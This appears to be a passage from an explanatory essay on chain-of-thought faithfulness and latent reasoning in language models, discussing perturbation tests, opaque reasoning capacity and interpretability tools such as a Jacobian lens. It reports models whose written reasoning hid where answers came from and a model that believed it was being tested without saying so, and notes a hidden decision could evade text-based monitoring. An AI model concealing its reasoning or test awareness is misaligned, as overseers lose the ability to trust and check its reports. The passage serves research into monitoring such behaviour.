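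This has the same structure as planning a rhyme, because Claude represented a later result and used it to choose the text that led there. Working backward like this is good writing in a couplet, but a reader of the calculation would think that the 0.8 had produced the 4.

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly reported its own sum instead of the rigged tool's result, but nothing in the text showed that it had ignored the tool. The text would therefore have misled a reader about where the answer came from in both cases, though only one answer depended on the user's suggestion.

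One way to test whether a written step matters is to change it and let the model continue. If someone replaces "0.8" with "0.5" and the model still concludes 4, the answer doesn't depend on that step. If the answer changes, the model is using the written step, but this doesn't show how it arrived at the original one. Similarly, if someone changes the culprit in a story's outline and the clues in the story change too, the outline is guiding the text.

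### How much current models do without writing

The R1 models that Liu and colleagues tested are small by current standards, so their near-zero latent scores on competition problems don't show what the best models can do. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a model that anyone can use presumably has this ability.

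A model can get better at answering without written reasoning even if it can't follow a longer chain of steps. A newer model might have more layers, but it might also do more in each layer, find more parallel shortcuts or remember more intermediate results. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models new problems with a controlled number of dependent steps, like the arrows between letters, and finding the number at which accuracy collapses. Redwood's opaque depth measures a network's capacity for silent calculation, and this test would show how much of that capacity a model uses.

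Written reasoning is most informative when a problem is too hard for a model to solve in one pass, because the model then has to put intermediate results into tokens, where people can look for them. People may not recognise these results, since a model could in principle encode them in ordinary-looking words. A plan that needs only a few steps doesn't have to appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept "rabbit" in its hidden states for a whole line, and a decision to hide something from a user might need no more computation than that.

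Some models have already left out relevant information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The autoencoders sometimes invent details, but other methods supported these findings. Lindsey also notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

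This has led researchers to read hidden states alongside the text. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a hidden state represents by measuring how small changes to the state affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Very noisy results at some positions distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar states, calculates a separate average for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

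Redwood has proposed that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow reasoning and communication that never appear as text. A model that passed hidden states from one step to the next could hold a long plan without writing any of it down. If a diffusion model passes only draft tokens between steps, people can read every draft, but if it also passes hidden states, the unreadable part of the computation can extend over the whole series of revisions.
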